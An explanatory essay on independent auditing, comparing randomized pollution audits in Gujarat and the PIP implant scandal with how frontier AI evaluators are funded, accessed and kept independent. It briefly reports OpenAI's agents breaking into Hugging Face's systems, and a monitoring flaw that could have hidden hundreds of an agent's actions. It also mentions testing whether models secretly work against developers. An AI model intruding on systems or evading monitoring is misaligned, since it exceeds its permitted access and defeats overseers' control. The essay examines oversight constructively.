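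Randomly assigning verifiers would stop developers from shopping for lenient ones, but Scholl objects that it would also destroy the competition that is supposed to improve testing. This objection seems too strong, because a regulator could assign verifiers at random and still give more work to those whose verdicts held up when rechecked. Verifiers would then compete on accuracy instead of for customers. An experiment in India came close to this.

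### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required factories likely to pollute heavily to submit an audit every year. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who visits in three seasons, measures smoke and waste water, and reports to the state's pollution regulator. The scheme already had safeguards much like accreditation. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification.

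Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the audits were unreliable. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, while an honest audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably skipping some readings.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator over two years. They randomly divided the eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. After they removed plants that turned out not to need an audit, 473 remained, of which 240 stayed under the old rules. The other 233 had new rules:

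1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, at the same places and usually within two weeks. Auditors knew that these back-checks could happen but not when.
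4. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise checks on plants that were under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 7% of readings for particles in boiler smoke at these plants were above the legal limit. The colleges found that 59% were.

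| Result at the end of the second year | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Excess of readings that auditors reported as within the limit, over all pollutants, compared with back-checks | 29 percentage points | about 5 points |
| Particle readings that auditors placed just under the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings that back-checks placed in the same range | 19% | 14% |

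The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some false reporting continued, since auditors still reported far more readings just under the limit than the back-checks found. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. The same firm was less likely to report a reading as compliant when the pool paid it, so better auditors do not explain the improvement.

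About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules. (The standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) Almost all of the fall was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by only three percentage points, which could be chance. The way the regulator punished violations probably explains this pattern. It ordered a power cut or threatened closure in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

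The fall in pollution is less certain than the fall in false reports. A few plants under the old rules had extremely high readings. Capping the most extreme values reduces the estimated fall to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think the readings were genuine. They tentatively estimate that the scheme cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300.

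Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so how much each contributed is unknown. Reported pollution jumped at the plants under the new rules when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent readings. Even with back-checks, auditors known for leniency would still win customers if plants chose their own auditors.

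### What would carry over to AI testing

Gujarat's original scheme suggests that accreditation alone may not keep certifiers honest. It had qualified staff, rotation and the threat of disqualification, yet roughly three in ten readings were falsely clean.

Random assignment would work for products such as mental-health chatbots if there were many similar products and several competent laboratories. It would work less well for the largest models, because few organisations can test them and each specialises in particular risks. An auditor also needs time to learn how a complex company works, and Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases.

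A fixed fee suits a test with a fixed amount of work, such as running 300 conversations and having clinicians read them, because the regulator can estimate the cost. A search for ways a model might deceive its developer has no natural end, so an assessor on a fixed fee earns more by stopping early.

Rechecking is harder to carry over to chatbots. In Gujarat, a second team could return to the same chimney and measure the same pollutant with the same method. Suppose a certifier runs 300 hidden conversations with each of 20 chatbots, all of which fail 1% of the time, and the regulator retests four of them with 300 new conversations each. The regulator should find about 12 failures, while a certifier that hid half of what it found would have reported about six for the same four chatbots. But if two honest testers found 18 failures between them, the split would be at least as uneven as 12 to 6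 about one time in four, so the regulator could not prove that the certifier had hidden any.

The regulator would do better to regrade the certifier's own transcripts. Unlike smoke, which has blown away by the time a second inspector arrives, a transcript does not change, so any difference between the grades must come from the grading. This works only if the rubric is narrow enough for clinicians to agree on the grades. Regrading also cannot show whether the certifier chose easy cases, so the regulator has to supply the cases.

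Judgments about a company are even harder to check for accuracy. If an auditor concludes that a developer takes warnings from its staff seriously, a second auditor can form another opinion but cannot measure the first auditor's error. A bonus for accuracy would then reward auditors for agreeing with whoever checked them.

The factories cleaned up partly because the regulator could disconnect their electricity. A more honest report on a chatbot will have less effect if nobody can keep the chatbot off the market.

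### Industrial silicone under a valid certificate

Europe's breast implant scandal shows how little a certifier may be required to check. In 2001, the French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) began filling many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier that PIP paid, had approved the design with a medical-grade gel and assessed the company's quality system. TÜV Rheinland made eight announced visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008, but it never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants examined.

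French inspectors found the industrial silicone in March 2010, after doctors had reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then an estimated 300,000 or more women worldwide had PIP implants. PIP's staff had hidden the evidence before TÜV's visits. In 2013 a French court sentenced the company's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison for fraud.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland. She argued that checking PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have shown that PIP was not using the approved gel. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or check a manufacturer's records. But if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations.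 The court left national law to decide when a certifier owed patients damages.

National courts reached different results. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim later in 2017, but in another PIP case in 2020 it accepted that a certifier that breached its duties could be liable to patients. In 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. The litigation concerned how thoroughly TÜV had checked, and did not establish that the fee had made it lenient.

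Paying TÜV from a public pool would not by itself have stopped it from making eight announced visits without examining an implant. The EU's current medical device law requires an unannounced audit at least once every five years, and the auditor has to test a sample. For a chatbot, the equivalent would be an unannounced test of the version customers are using.

### Money and access in AI evaluation

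In December 2026, most outside testing of the largest models still depended on voluntary agreements. METR, the nonprofit that measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by not accepting payment from AI companies. It can afford to refuse their money because it has other funding. CNBC reported that METR had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, METR helped investigate without taking a fee.

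METR still depends on the companies' goodwill even though it refuses their money. According to NPR, it discloses that working with unreleased models and using products for free that would otherwise be expensive to run give it an incentive to stay on good terms with AI companies. California assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators had admitted to her that they watch what they say for fear of losing access.

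Commercial evaluators are growing too. Vals AI, a start-up that tests how models perform in particular industries, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round, CNBC reported. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked CNBC whether an auditor would still get business after an unfavourable report.

Developers also control how long a test lasts. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine GPT-6 Astra before release but received four, according to NPR. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work. Like SecureBio, Gujarat's auditors lacked the resources for a full test.

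In September, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking for standards of independence. They wanted developers to use evaluators who keep full editorial control and who disclose and reduce conflicts of interest, Jefferson Public Radio reported. They also wanted several groups to have the same access as a company's own safety staff.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking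 too much to outside safety groups, and he denied sharing its intellectual property (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). The three warned that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

OpenAI replied that an investigation had found the researchers broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. Its statement, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes at length, described a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers' letter had mentioned. OpenAI also said it had never dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns and would still bring in outside assessors.

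Neither account is easy to check, because OpenAI has not published the findings of its investigation and the researchers say they have not seen the details. The case could affect testing whoever is right. An assessor inside a company relies on employees to point out what the documents leave out, and employees who have seen three colleagues lose their jobs may say less.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have put in place

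OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access". On 16 November the company named four groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will run one assessment of alignment (whether models do what people intend) and one of monitoring. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. Transluce, a research nonprofit, will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will analyse models during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so that assignment is closer to consulting than to an audit.

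The assessors can see unreleased models, source code and training data, depending on the task, but critics focused on the limits of their access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

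Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) pointed out that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed in October. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) Still, the terms for publication have improved. METR and Redwood Research sent one researcher each to a pilot at OpenAI in July and August, and found flaws including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

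*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Apollo's terms, which allow Apollo to publish two reports. OpenAI can ask for redactions to protect confidential information but not because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

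Anthropic is embedding staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, with employee-like access, and is paying for the work directly. Another part of Accenture helps Anthropic sell its AI tools to businesses, NPR reported, and neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict. Anthropic said in its announcement that in the long term, funding should come from pooled or government sources. So far it has offered broader access than OpenAI has, but to a firm with a stronger commercial reason to please it.

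### Four remedies

Each of the main remedies deals with a different source of pressure on the tester.

| Remedy | What it prevents | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | A developer threatening to withhold the fee | A developer threatening to withhold access |
| Assignment by a regulator | Shopping for a lenient tester | Careless work, since the customer cannot leave |
| Rechecks with hidden items | Invented or skimped test results | Judgments that nobody can repeat |
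| Publication rights | A developer burying a bad result | Testers softening a report before they write it |

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that leading developers pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a fund (about $10 million to $50 million each). An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them, and no assessor could stay with the same company indefinitely. Because the contribution rises with spending, small companies would pay little. But the paper suggests that an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, start the fund, and companies that contribute voluntarily can stop when they dislike a report. A legal duty to pay would prevent this. Developers would still decide which assessors to give access to unless the law also governed access.

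Finance offers a discouraging precedent for having a regulator assign the tester. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to certain securities, but the final law asked mainly for a study, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never set up the board. Assignment may be easier to introduce in AI because the market is new and few certifiers have customers to lose. California's advisers have already suggested considering this approach.

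Rechecks look cheap compared with certification. An independent check of a chatbot's suicide-risk claim cost about $47,500 in the earlier estimates, so rechecking one certificate in five, as in Gujarat, would add about $9,500 to the average cost of a $200,000 certificate. The organisation doing the rechecks must not compete with the certifiers or work for the same developers. Duflo and colleagues used colleges that could not audit the plants in the experiment, but still warned that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

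Publication rights cost almost nothing, but developers have legitimate secrets and need time to repair dangerous flaws. OpenAI asks for time to fix findings before publication in its principles for assessors, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. Many security researchers give a software company 90 days to fix a flaw, then publish whether or not it has done so. A regulator could set a similar deadline, receive the unredacted report and let the assessor state what the public version leaves out. Certifiers should also have to register their tests in advance, like the evaluators who use enclaves, so that developers cannot hide failed attempts.
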